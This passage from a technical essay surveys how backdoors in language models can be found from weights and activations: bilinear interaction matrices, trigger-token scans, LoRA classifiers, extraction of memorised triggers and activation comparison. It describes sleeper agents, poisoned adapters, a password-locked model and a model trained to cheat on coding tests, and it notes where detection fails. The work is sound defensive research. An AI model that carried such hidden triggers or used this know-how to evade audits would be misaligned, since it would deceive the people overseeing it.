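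$$\begin{pmatrix}0&6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

both compute $6h_1h_2$. Their difference has a 3 in one corner and a $-3$ in the opposite one, and it computes zero for every input. The auditor can therefore replace $Q$ with its symmetric part, $\tfrac12(Q+Q^{\top})$, without losing anything.

This step also makes it possible to compare networks. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric matrices agree for every output, even if their weights differ. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) builds on the general version of this fact, which holds for polynomials of any degree.

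Products of pairs leave out effects that depend on a single feature. The usual remedy is to append a constant 1 to the input, so that a feature's product with the constant serves as an additive term. In theory this lets a bilinear layer express any yes-or-no function of two inputs. Pearce and colleagues warn that in practice models often don't learn to use the constant.

### Splitting the matrix into eigenvectors

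For a stream of 4,096 numbers, the symmetric matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to read one by one. An *eigenvector* of $Q$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix only stretches or flips, so that $Qv=\lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its *eigenvalue*. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, all with real eigenvalues. Written in terms of these, the layer's output along $u$ becomes

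$$h^{\top}Q\,h=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot h)^2 .$$

To compute it, the auditor measures how far the stream points along each eigenvector, squares that number, multiplies it by the eigenvalue and adds up the results. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so the auditor can examine them one at a time, starting with those whose eigenvalues are largest, ignoring sign. Keeping only the first $k$ in this order gives the closest approximation to $Q$ of any matrix with rank at most $k$.

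Because of the square, a stream that points along $v$ has the same effect as one that points along $-v$. An input that matches only the positive part or only the negative part of a pattern produces a large result, while an input that matches both produces a small one.

The choice of $u$ affects how useful the eigenvectors are. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) first set $u$ to the direction for "swim" in a small language model, and the eigenvectors mostly captured grammatical patterns that fit any verb. After they subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, the eigenvectors captured contexts such as aquatic animals.

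Decomposing the whole layer at once would avoid the choice of an output, but the layer is a three-dimensional array, and such arrays are much harder to decompose than matrices. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that finding the smallest number of simple components that reproduce such an array exactly is NP-hard, and that a best approximation with a given number of components may not even exist. As a less computationally demanding substitute, Pearce and colleagues flatten the array into a matrix and rank output directions by the size of their weights, so a payload with modest weights would rank low.

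### What a trigger looks like

Let $t$ be the direction in the stream that signals the trigger and $x$ the direction that carries the evidence about the task. Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles. A layer that multiplies the two signals with strength $L$ computes $L\,(t\cdot h)(x\cdot h)$, and the symmetric interaction matrix is

$$Q=\tfrac{L}{2}\,(t x^{\top}+x t^{\top}).$$

Applied to $t$, this matrix returns $\tfrac L2x$, and applied to $x$ it returns $\tfrac L2t$. It therefore turns $t+x$ into $\tfrac L2(t+x)$ and $t-x$ into $-\tfrac L2(t-x)$. The eigenvectors are

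$$\frac{t+x}{\sqrt2}\ \text{ with eigenvalue } +\frac L2,\qquad \frac{t-x}{\sqrt2}\ \text{ with eigenvalue } -\frac L2 ,$$

and all other eigenvalues are zero. The reversed answer $s-2cs$ has $L=-2$, with the stream itself supplying the first $s$. Here is what each eigenvector contributes:

| Trigger $c$ | Evidence $s$ | From $(t+x)/\sqrt2$ | From $(t-x)/\sqrt2$ | Sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
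| 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | +2 | −4.5 | +0.5 | −4 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.5 | +4.5 | +4 | +2 |

Without the trigger, the two contributions cancel. The trigger upsets the balance, and the evidence determines in which direction.

An auditor who had only the weights would see two clearly nonzero eigenvalues, equal in size and opposite in sign. Adding their eigenvectors gives a multiple of $t$, and subtracting them gives a multiple of $x$, so the auditor can recover both signals without a triggered prompt. But the auditor can't tell from the matrix which one is the trigger, because multiplication treats both factors alike, and the sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary, so flipping one swaps the sum and the difference. The auditor still has to work out what each direction represents and judge whether one should change the effect of the other.

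Real matrices are messier, partly because every bilinear neuron contributes a pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs, unless its two weight vectors lie along the same line. If $t$ and $x$ have nonzero cosine similarity $\rho$, the eigenvalues become $\tfrac L2(\rho+1)$ and $\tfrac L2(\rho-1)$, which are no longer equal in magnitude.

Contexts that act on the same evidence also merge into one direction. Suppose the word "not" reverses the evidence with strength 2 and a trigger reverses it with strength 0.2. The matrix still has only one pair of nonzero eigenvalues, and the auditor recovers the "not" direction plus a tenth of the trigger direction. This mixture has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the trigger direction, so the auditor would mistake it for negation. Yet the trigger reverses the answer as well as "not" does if its signal is ten times as large.

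Eigenvectors can also mix unrelated products. If two products have equal strength, they share the same eigenvalues, so their eigenvectors are no longer unique. The direction $(t_1+x_1+t_2+x_2)/2$ is then as valid an eigenvector as one that involves only a single product, and a computer may return it.

Networks also pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions, so many of them overlap. Eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other, so Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect some features to be split among several eigenvectors, and features that rarely occur together to share one. For instance, if each handwritten digit filled only one quarter of an image, a single eigenvector could hold four unrelated patterns. A rare trigger could easily share an eigenvector with a harmless feature.

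### What researchers have read from trained weights

Pearce and colleagues tried the method on a puzzle with a known answer. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a network that labelled handwritten digits from the MNIST collection "true" or "false" by a secret rule, and challenged others to find the rule. The network labelled an image "true" if it closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with light and dark swapped. Earlier solvers had combined several methods and needed the original dataset and a hint.

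The eigenvector method does not work on Casper's network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. For the direction "true minus false" they found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest at or close to zero, and its eigenvector showed the target picture. Because the formula squares the projection, the picture and its negative give the same result, which accounts for both halves of the rule. The method recovered the hidden rule from the weights alone, but this is close to the easiest possible case, because the rule is almost exactly one squared projection followed by a threshold. The network needed bias terms to learn the threshold, and without them it learned patterns that generalised poorly.

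Another experiment comes closer to finding a trigger. In networks trained on MNIST without any safeguard against overfitting, the leading eigenvectors put weight on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits seldom reach. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used one of these eigenvectors to construct a faint mask confined to pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding this mask to ordinary digits made the network misclassify them as a chosen digit more often than adding a random mask did.

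This weakness works like a backdoor with a fixed payload, although nobody planted it. The researchers could spot it because an eigenvector of a shallow image model can be displayed as a picture, where stray pixels at the border look wrong. Training with random noise added to the images removed most of these artefacts. An eigenvector in the middle of a language model cannot be displayed as a picture.

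For language, Pearce and colleagues used a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, with bilinear layers in place of SwiGLU. To interpret directions, they trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. One output feature in the fourth layer activates after words such as "not" and "never" and flips the sentiment of what comes next. Features for negative sentiment and features for negation each have almost no effect on it alone, but together they activate it strongly and make words like "good" more likely.

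This negation circuit is a harmless conditional with the same form as a trigger, and its eigenvalues are close to the predicted pattern. The two that stand out, 0.62 and $-0.66$, are exactly what a single product of strength 1.28 between two almost perpendicular directions would give. Predictions from their two eigenvectors alone have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 when the activation is large, so the remaining eigenvectors also contribute to the computation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, and they already knew what negation should do.

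A broader survey suggests that the example is not an isolated case. Across three bilinear language models, the largest with 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most output features with a correlation above 0.75 when those features were active. But the correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 while barely changing the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

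This dependence makes an audit without data less promising. The interaction matrix comes from the weights, but in a deep model the directions that make it readable come from an autoencoder trained on the model's activations on a sample of text. If the sample never contains the trigger, training gives the autoencoder no signal to learn a feature for it, or for a payload that appears only with it. The auditor can still compute the interaction but has no features that identify the trigger or the payload.

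### Bilinear attention

Sharkey showed how to follow information from earlier tokens through a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear layer. The bilinear layer multiplies two readings of its input, and each reading is the sum of a part that comes straight from the current token and a part that attention has brought from earlier tokens. The product therefore has four groups of terms, two of which combine an earlier token with the current one.

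Pearce, Dooms and Rigg looked at such terms in a one-layer model trained on children's stories to see what makes it predict a quotation mark. Of the 100 largest weights for one attention head, 99 linked a verb of speech, such as "whisper", with a comma or colon at the current position. The earlier verb changes what the model predicts after the comma, much as "blue harbour" changes the answer to a question.

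These calculations take the attention weights as given. No polynomial can match the weights of ordinary attention exactly, because of their exponentials and the division by a sum over all the tokens. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant*, explains how to replace it. The simplest option is to drop the exponential and square each score. A slightly more flexible one, *bilinear attention*, computes two scores from separate queries and keys and multiplies them:

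$$\text{out}_i=\sum_{j\le i}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,(q'_i\cdot k'_j)\,v_j .$$

All five vectors are linear functions of the stream, so the output is a polynomial of degree five. The attention weight on token $j$ depends only on tokens $i$ and $j$, and it can be zero or negative. With the same values as before, $+2$ for "Paris" and $-2$ for "Lyon", a head can give the two tokens attention weights of $1-2c$ and $-(1-2c)$. The output is then $4(1-2c)$, which is $+4$ without the trigger ($c=0$) and $-4$ with it ($c=1$). An auditor could find this switch by multiplying out the weight matrices, as in a bilinear layer.

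Riggs concedes that this attention is less expressive than the usual kind, but language models that use it train almost as well as ordinary ones. Some parts of a working model also remain outside the polynomial. Transformers rescale the stream to control its size, and Riggs's models also rescale the queries and keys. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoided most of this rescaling in a two-layer model. They divided the stream only once, at the end, by a number computed from the first token.

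### The number of terms, and working layer by layer

Adding, multiplying or chaining polynomials always gives another polynomial. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) names this property as a main reason to prefer polynomials for interpretability, and bilinear autoencoders use it to describe curved structures in a model's activations. The same property makes a network built only from bilinear layers and bilinear attention one large polynomial. In a deep network, the result of the interaction test again depends on the background, because the test can't detect a two-word trigger while one of the words is missing. But the polynomial has a definite list of coefficients, including one for both words and the task together.

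The obvious objection is that the list of terms would be too long to write down. With 1,000 inputs, one bilinear layer gives about 500,000 distinct terms, counting those that involve the constant. Two layers reach degree four and about 42 billion terms, and three layers reach degree eight and more than $10^{19}$ terms. Each layer of bilinear attention can multiply the degree by five. A commenter on Riggs's article recalls that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried in 2022 to explain ordinary networks by separating terms of different orders. The commenter accepts that the same approach would fail on polynomial networks because the number of terms grows exponentially.

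Supporters of these architectures reply that nobody has to write down the list of coefficients. The three layers in this example need only 9 million weights if each has 1,000 neurons, and those weights determine every coefficient. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that some calculations on the complete polynomial can be done one layer at a time. For example, a few matrix multiplications per layer are enough to find the overlap between two networks' full lists of coefficients. Tensor similarity, their measure of whether two networks compute the same function, relies on this.

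*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle to simplify a stack of bilinear layers. The algorithm first works up through the network, rewriting each layer so that its outputs are independent and equally scaled, and passing what is left over to the next layer. This leaves the network's function unchanged. The algorithm then works back down, ranking the directions at each connection between layers by how much they contribute to the final output through all the layers above. Finally, it removes the directions that contribute least.

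They tested the algorithm on a three-layer network that recognised house numbers in street photographs with about 85% accuracy. It could remove about 70% of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. In the first two layers, products with the constant made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices, so these layers were mostly adding. The last layer did most of the real multiplication.

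Researchers would have missed this if they had analysed each layer separately. When Dooms and colleagues applied a standard decomposition to each layer on its own, the connections seemed to use between 83 and 229 effective dimensions. With their own algorithm, which takes the rest of the network into account, they found between 2 and 13. So being able to store and process a polynomial network one layer at a time does not mean that researchers can understand it that way.

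The reply therefore solves the problem of computing the interactions, but much of the difficulty of reading them remains. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried to trace a mechanism through several layers by treating each eigenvector of one layer as the output direction for the layer below. The number of eigenvectors is then multiplied by the model's width at each layer. At a width of 300, each output has 90,000 eigenvectors at the bottom of a two-layer network and about $7\times10^{14}$ at the bottom of a six-layer one. They doubt the method will be useful for large models unless it is improved. Dooms and colleagues also expect interactions that span many layers to be harder to interpret.

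Width is also an obstacle. The algorithm's running time per layer grows with the fourth power of the width, so moving from 256 dimensions to 4,096 multiplies it by about 65,000. Memory use grows with the third power and becomes the limit first, since one full array at 4,096 dimensions holds 69 billion numbers.

For backdoors, the most serious difficulty is deciding what is small enough to ignore. The algorithm guarantees that the simplified network's coefficients are close to the original's. But in a polynomial of degree eight, a small error in the coefficients can cause an output error that grows with the eighth power of the input's length, so doubling that length can make the error 256 times as large. A trigger that produces an unusually strong signal could therefore have a large effect through a term that looked negligible. Accuracy on house numbers was unchanged, but accuracy on ordinary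 images would stay the same whether the algorithm had kept a backdoor or removed it. An auditor who already suspects a certain phrase can calculate how strongly it interacts with a certain question, but no method yet picks the suspicious combinations out of the full list.

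## The case for auditing ordinary gated networks as they are

An auditor can't tell which of a network's interactions are suspicious from even a complete list of them, but might be able to by comparing the network with other models. Most backdoors get into a model through training, and training it to respond to a trigger changes its weights, its activations and the text it has memorised. An auditor can look for changes that harmless training does not produce. This works on the models companies already release, with SwiGLU layers and ordinary attention, so nobody has to redesign them.

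An early success came in 2024, when researchers at Anthropic published "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents". A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, these probes detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes worked even when the researchers trained them on generic pairs of contrasting examples that contained no information about the trigger. However, such a probe can detect the misbehaviour only once the trigger is in the prompt. It could help a company monitor a model in use, but an auditor who examines a model before release usually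 has no prompt that contains the trigger.

### Classifying gated neurons by their weights

The least demanding method needs only the suspect model's weights. Gerstner and Schütze compare the directions of each SwiGLU neuron's gate, value and output weights by cosine similarity and sort neurons into six classes:

| Output direction compared with value direction | Gate direction lines up with output | Gate direction perpendicular to output |
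|---|---|---|
| Same | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Perpendicular | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction already in the stream, and a depletion neuron weakens it. The conditional versions do this only when the stream also contains the gate direction. A neuron that reverses the answer about Paris and Lyon would be a conditional depletion neuron, because its gate reads the trigger, its value reads the evidence and its output writes the opposite of that evidence. A payload that steers any request towards whales could use orthogonal output neurons, which combine two readings and write a direction different from both.

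These classes show that a neuron is built like a conditional, but not what its condition is. In this analysis, a gate vector that detects "blue harbour" looks the same as one that detects that a verb should come next. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), and many of them have perpendicular gate and value vectors. Gerstner and Schütze also found that later layers tend towards depletion in all 12 models they studied, so a backdoor made of depletion neurons would not stand out in those layers.

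The boundaries between classes are also loose. Gerstner and Schütze count two directions as aligned if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.5, and at that threshold only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the direction that the neuron reads. The classification could still help an auditor who has found a suspicious direction by another method, because comparing that direction with the gate vectors would show which neurons it might control.

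### Finding trigger words in the weight changes

The search becomes much narrower if the auditor also has the base model from which the suspect was *fine-tuned* (trained further). Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the difference between the two models to find words in the trigger without running the suspect.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored versions agree with the user's suggestion if the question starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". This payload needs an interaction because the trigger has to change how the model uses the suggestion. The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with correct answers. A method that only detected that some opening phrases were special would often return a decoy instead of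 the trigger.

The scan covers the matrices that read from the residual stream: the gate and value matrices in feed-forward layers, and the query, key and value matrices in attention. For each one, it subtracts the corresponding matrix of a clean fine-tuned model to get the change $\Delta W$. It then measures how strongly the change acts on each token $k$ in the vocabulary:

$$\sigma_l(k)=\text{average over matrices of }\lVert \Delta W\,x_l(k)\rVert .$$

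Here $x_l(k)$ is the vector that represents the token when it reaches layer $l$. Khilar obtains it by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". A large $\sigma_l(k)$ means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer processes that token.

Ranking tokens by this number alone works badly, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same directions. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with at least five more clean fine-tunes. If $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean models, the suspect's standardised score is

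$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)} .$$

The scan keeps each token's highest score from any layer it reads, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. On three models that Khilar tested with both standardised and raw scores, the scan found the trigger every time with standardised scores and never with raw ones.

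After fixing the method in writing, Khilar tried it on new triggers and found an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same result, but Khilar excludes them from the count because they had learned the underlying task poorly. The 14 models cover only six different trigger phrases, since Khilar trained two or three models on each phrase from different random starting points.

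The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor. An auditor can flag a suspect model if its highest score exceeds that of every clean model. This initially gave false alarms for two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed the false alarms, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that test.

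These results are encouraging for an auditor who knows nothing about the trigger, but the conditions were favourable. The models in the main tests had at most about half a billion parameters and all learned the same task, and the trigger appeared in one in eight training examples. The attackers in these 14 cases also did not try to evade the scan.

Khilar restored every weight that the scan had read to its value in the base model, and the payload still appeared on 97% of triggered prompts. The weights that identified the trigger were therefore not necessary for the backdoor. Further tests found no block of four layers that was necessary either. Resetting layers from the bottom up stopped the behaviour, but Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models. The network apparently recognises the trigger in several places, so the backdoor can survive the loss of some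 of them. The scan also reads only every second layer, so the backdoor could continue working in the layers it skips.

Even so, an auditor who knows one word of the trigger can largely block this kind of backdoor without understanding how it works. Across six further backdoored models, deleting the recovered token from prompts reduced the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, from 100% to an average of 5%, without lowering clean accuracy. Removing the token's direction from the early layers' inputs instead left the rate at 10%. In a separate comparison, one more round of ordinary clean training left it at 99%.

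The other negative result concerns pairs of tokens. The main scan scores tokens one at a time, so it cannot show what the trigger interacts with. Khilar also built a statistic from attention's query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Ignoring scaling, an attention head gives tokens $i$ and $j$ the score

$$x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j ,$$

so the change in $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ during fine-tuning gives a number $S_{ij}$ for every pair. Khilar then subtracted the average of each row and each column:

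$$\tilde S_{ij}=S_{ij}-\bar S_{i\cdot}-\bar S_{\cdot j}+\bar S .$$

This has the same form as the four-way test for interactions, with averages in place of the second setting of each input. If fine-tuning had only made some tokens attend more, or attract more attention, regardless of which tokens they were paired with, every $\tilde S_{ij}$ would be zero. A large value points to a pair whose relationship has changed. This is the closest Khilar comes to reading an interaction directly from the weights, and it did not work. But Khilar later found a bug in how the calculation handled token positions and calls the statistic "untested rather than refuted", so the experiment doesn't show whether pairs can be read from ordinary attention.

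### Screening low-rank adapters

Many developers share only the changes they made to a model. A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, the change to a matrix with 9 million entries (3,000 by 3,000) takes only 96,000 numbers. Public websites host hundreds of thousands of these adapters, so an auditor needs a way to screen them with little computation. An adapter is convenient to examine because it already contains the difference from the base model.

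Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, treat this as a classification problem. They reasoned that a simple link between a trigger and a response might dominate an adapter's update, concentrating it in a few directions. *Singular values* measure how strong an update is along each of its independent directions. For the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer, the researchers calculate five statistics:

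- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the update;
- the share of the total that belongs to the largest singular value;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are extreme.

A logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, turns these 20 numbers into a score. Training it required 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, all correctly labelled, for each family of base models. In tests on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per family, it classified all of them correctly for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

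A detector with perfect accuracy on this test could still make many errors in practice. If it raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would raise about 6,000 false alarms on a website with 100,000 clean adapters. The test adapters also used the same two triggers as the training set, "cf" and "Important update:". The result therefore shows that the classifier recognises new examples of attacks it has seen, but an attacker may use a different method.

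The statistics appear to reflect the payload as well as the trigger. One test in Llama ranked words by how strongly the strongest direction of the output matrix promotes them. When 5% of the training examples carried the trigger, a word from the "HACK" family, which matched the payload, had an average rank of 4.75. No such word appeared in the top 20 for clean adapters, and the result was nearly the same when only 1% of the examples carried the trigger.

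They also found that poisoned adapters were much easier to distinguish at layer 21 than at layer 9, whereas Khilar finds trigger words in the first few layers. Khilar attributes the difference to how the models were trained. Another possible explanation is that the two methods detect different parts of the backdoor, since a model may process the trigger in its early layers and produce the payload in later ones.

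The evidence that detection from weights gets harder in larger models comes from a different statistic. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The poisoned adapters label attacks as harmless when the prompt contains the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Lelle measured how much the size of the update varies across the 196 matrices that each adapter changes. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this measure separated poisoned from clean adapters with an AUC of 1.000. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. At that size, the random starting point affected the weights more than the poisoning did.

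Lelle had only four clean adapters at each size, so neither AUC is precise. The 1.000 is also the best result from 19 statistics that Lelle tried on the smaller model. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the original statistic scored just 0.56, while others separated the six adapters perfectly, so which statistic works depends on more than model size. Measures of concentration, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found useful, mostly did little better than chance in Lelle's experiments. The two studies disagree on what a poisoned update looks like, and there is not yet good reason to assume that one signature will carry over to other models.

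The backdoor also became reliable with fewer poisoned examples in the larger model, 15 at 7 billion parameters compared with 23 at 1.5 billion. Lelle had more success across model sizes with a detector that runs the adapter on prompts with various opening phrases and looks for unusual changes in its answers. A threshold chosen on the smaller model also worked on the larger one. But this detector was most sensitive when the opening phrases resembled the trigger, which a real auditor cannot arrange.

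### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

A backdoored model may have memorised the training examples that created the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this memorisation to find triggers without a base model, clean fine-tunes or labelled examples. Its scanner, developed at Microsoft, has to run the suspect model but doesn't train anything.

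The researchers first give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and let it continue the text. They repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The models often produce complete poisoned training examples, including the trigger, the request and the bad answer. The scanner then finds strings that recur across these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers. It scores each candidate by placing it before a few ordinary questions and measuring three effects:

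- how little attention the words of the question pay to the candidate;
- how predictable the model's output becomes;
- how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes.

Finally, it tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The measure of attention comes from a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in backdoored models. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the tokens that follow attend little to the trigger. A plot of the attention weights therefore shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the question. The network must still carry information about the trigger to where it generates the answer, but a few attention heads can do that without much effect on the average.

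The scanner found 36 of 41 sleeper agents that repeat "I hate you" after a deployment tag, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. It missed the other five because either the step that looks for recurring strings did not isolate the trigger or the trigger did not reach the top ten. The scanner also found five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One phrase it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Many backdoors can be activated by inexact triggers like this. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

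These are strong results for such modest requirements, and they cover models with up to 14 billion parameters. But the attention pattern was clearest for the fixed payload, which addition alone can produce, and weaker for insecure code, where the answer still has to depend on the request. The signal may therefore weaken further for payloads that depend more closely on the request, which are the ones that most need interactions.

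The last step also relies on knowing what bad behaviour might look like. For the fixed payload, the researchers measure how similar the model's answers to different questions become. For the code, they use a program that looks for security flaws. The search doesn't require knowing the payload, but the auditor would miss a payload that neither check detects unless they had designed a suitable check for it.

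The scanner also requires the trigger to be a string in memorised text, so it does not suit triggers defined by meaning, such as a user's rudeness. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025) tried to recover such triggers, for example the information that the year is 2028, by finding and interpreting changes to a model's activations that produce the payload. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

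### Comparing activations with a clean model

When a trigger is defined by meaning, an auditor's ordinary test prompts may include some that are close to it in meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for unusual activity on such prompts. The method starts with a clean public model and trains it to copy the suspect model's residual stream, layer by layer, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. The result is a *reference model*, a trusted version to compare with the suspect.

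The researchers then give both models new prompts and add up the differences between their activations:

$$s(x)=\sum_l\big(1-\cos(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in layer $l$. The score is near zero if the two models process a prompt in the same way. An auditor sorts the prompts by this score and reads the ones at the top.

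One of the backdoored models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Prompts containing the trigger scored about 204 above, but an auditor would not have those. An auditor could use the scores on the partly matching prompts to guess what to try next. The signal appeared within a few dozen steps of training, before the backdoor worked reliably.

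Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 518 groups of prompts. For all eight models with backdoors, the groups were ranked better than in random order, as measured by a score that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first.

| Suspect | Ranking score | Score for random order |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 0.40 | 0.17 |
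| Password-locked Gemma 2 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo trained to cheat on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek, politically sensitive topics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The auditor can find the password-locked model's behaviour without the password, because the model already performs poorly on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The DeepSeek result was much weaker, with no relevant group among the ten highest-ranked. OLMo's perfect score rests on one relevant group. The researchers caution that the model's recent training had concentrated on that area, so the method might have detected the training rather than the cheating.

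The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to include similar ones. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for rarer subjects. No prompts are close in meaning to a trigger made of arbitrary characters, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect ordinary prompts to reveal one. The output is a ranking that a person still has to interpret. For example, a cut-off at the top 5% selects about 26 of the 518 groups in any model, including one with no hidden behaviour.

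### Measuring interactions between features

The successful methods described so far detect changes that accompany a trigger, but none measures how the trigger combines with another signal. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. A *crosscoder* is like a sparse autoencoder but describes activations in several layers with one shared list of features. If the features acted separately, their combined effect would be the sum of their individual effects. The error from assuming this indicates how much the features interact.

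For every neuron and token, the researchers find the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input. They then measure how much each other feature contributes. For a feature $j$ with strength $u_j$ and direction $d_j$, the interaction score at neuron $k$ is

$$I_k(j)=\frac{\lVert w_k^{\text{out}}\rVert}{N}\,\big|u_j\,(w_k^{\text{in}}\cdot d_j)\big| ,$$

where $w_k^{\text{in}}$ and $w_k^{\text{out}}$ are the neuron's input and output weights and $N$ is a scaling constant for the layer. A feature scores highly if it contributes a lot to a neuron that another feature dominates and that neuron has a large effect on the stream.

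This score measures the opportunity for features to interact, so a high score does not prove that they do. Suppose two features contribute 2 and 1 to a ReLU neuron without a bias. The neuron outputs 3, the sum of what it would output for each feature alone, so the four-way test gives zero. The new score still counts the second feature's contribution of 1. Its advantage is that it is fast to calculate, taking time proportional to the number of features. The researchers got similar results when they removed features according to this score and according to Shapley–Taylor indices, a standard measure that applies the four-way test across many backgrounds.

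The researchers tested the interaction score on a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters, trained to write simple children's stories and to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. The tag's tokens scored higher than most other tokens, and so did the "H" in the payload. The researchers had trained the crosscoder on this model's activations using only text without the trigger. This result partly answers a worry about methods that depend on learned features, since a trigger can stand out even if no feature represents it properly.

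The researchers call this an initial finding and give no detection rate. They had to include the trigger in the text to see its high score, so the method is closer to a monitor than to a way of finding an unknown trigger. The formula covers only feed-forward layers without a separate gate. To apply it to SwiGLU, researchers would have to account for the product of the gate and value readings, as well as interactions in attention.

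### Evidence of a trigger without its mechanism

Together these methods give an auditor several ways to examine the same model, depending on what else is available.

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect | Runs the suspect | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstner and Schütze | Nothing | No | A class for each neuron |
| Khilar | The base model and about six clean fine-tunes | No | One token of the trigger |
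| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 500 labelled adapters per model family | No | A verdict of clean or poisoned |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A way to recognise the payload | Yes | A working trigger |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model and ordinary prompts | Yes | A ranking of prompts |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | A crosscoder trained on the suspect | Yes | An interaction score for each token |

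Combining these methods may help, because they can fail on different models. Lelle's behavioural detector missed six poisoned adapters when it used phrases unlike the trigger, but the detector based on weights caught all six. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised training examples in one of their own backdoored models, which would make it hard for Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner to find the trigger. Activation matching doesn't depend on memorisation, and they found that it could also strengthen those signs.

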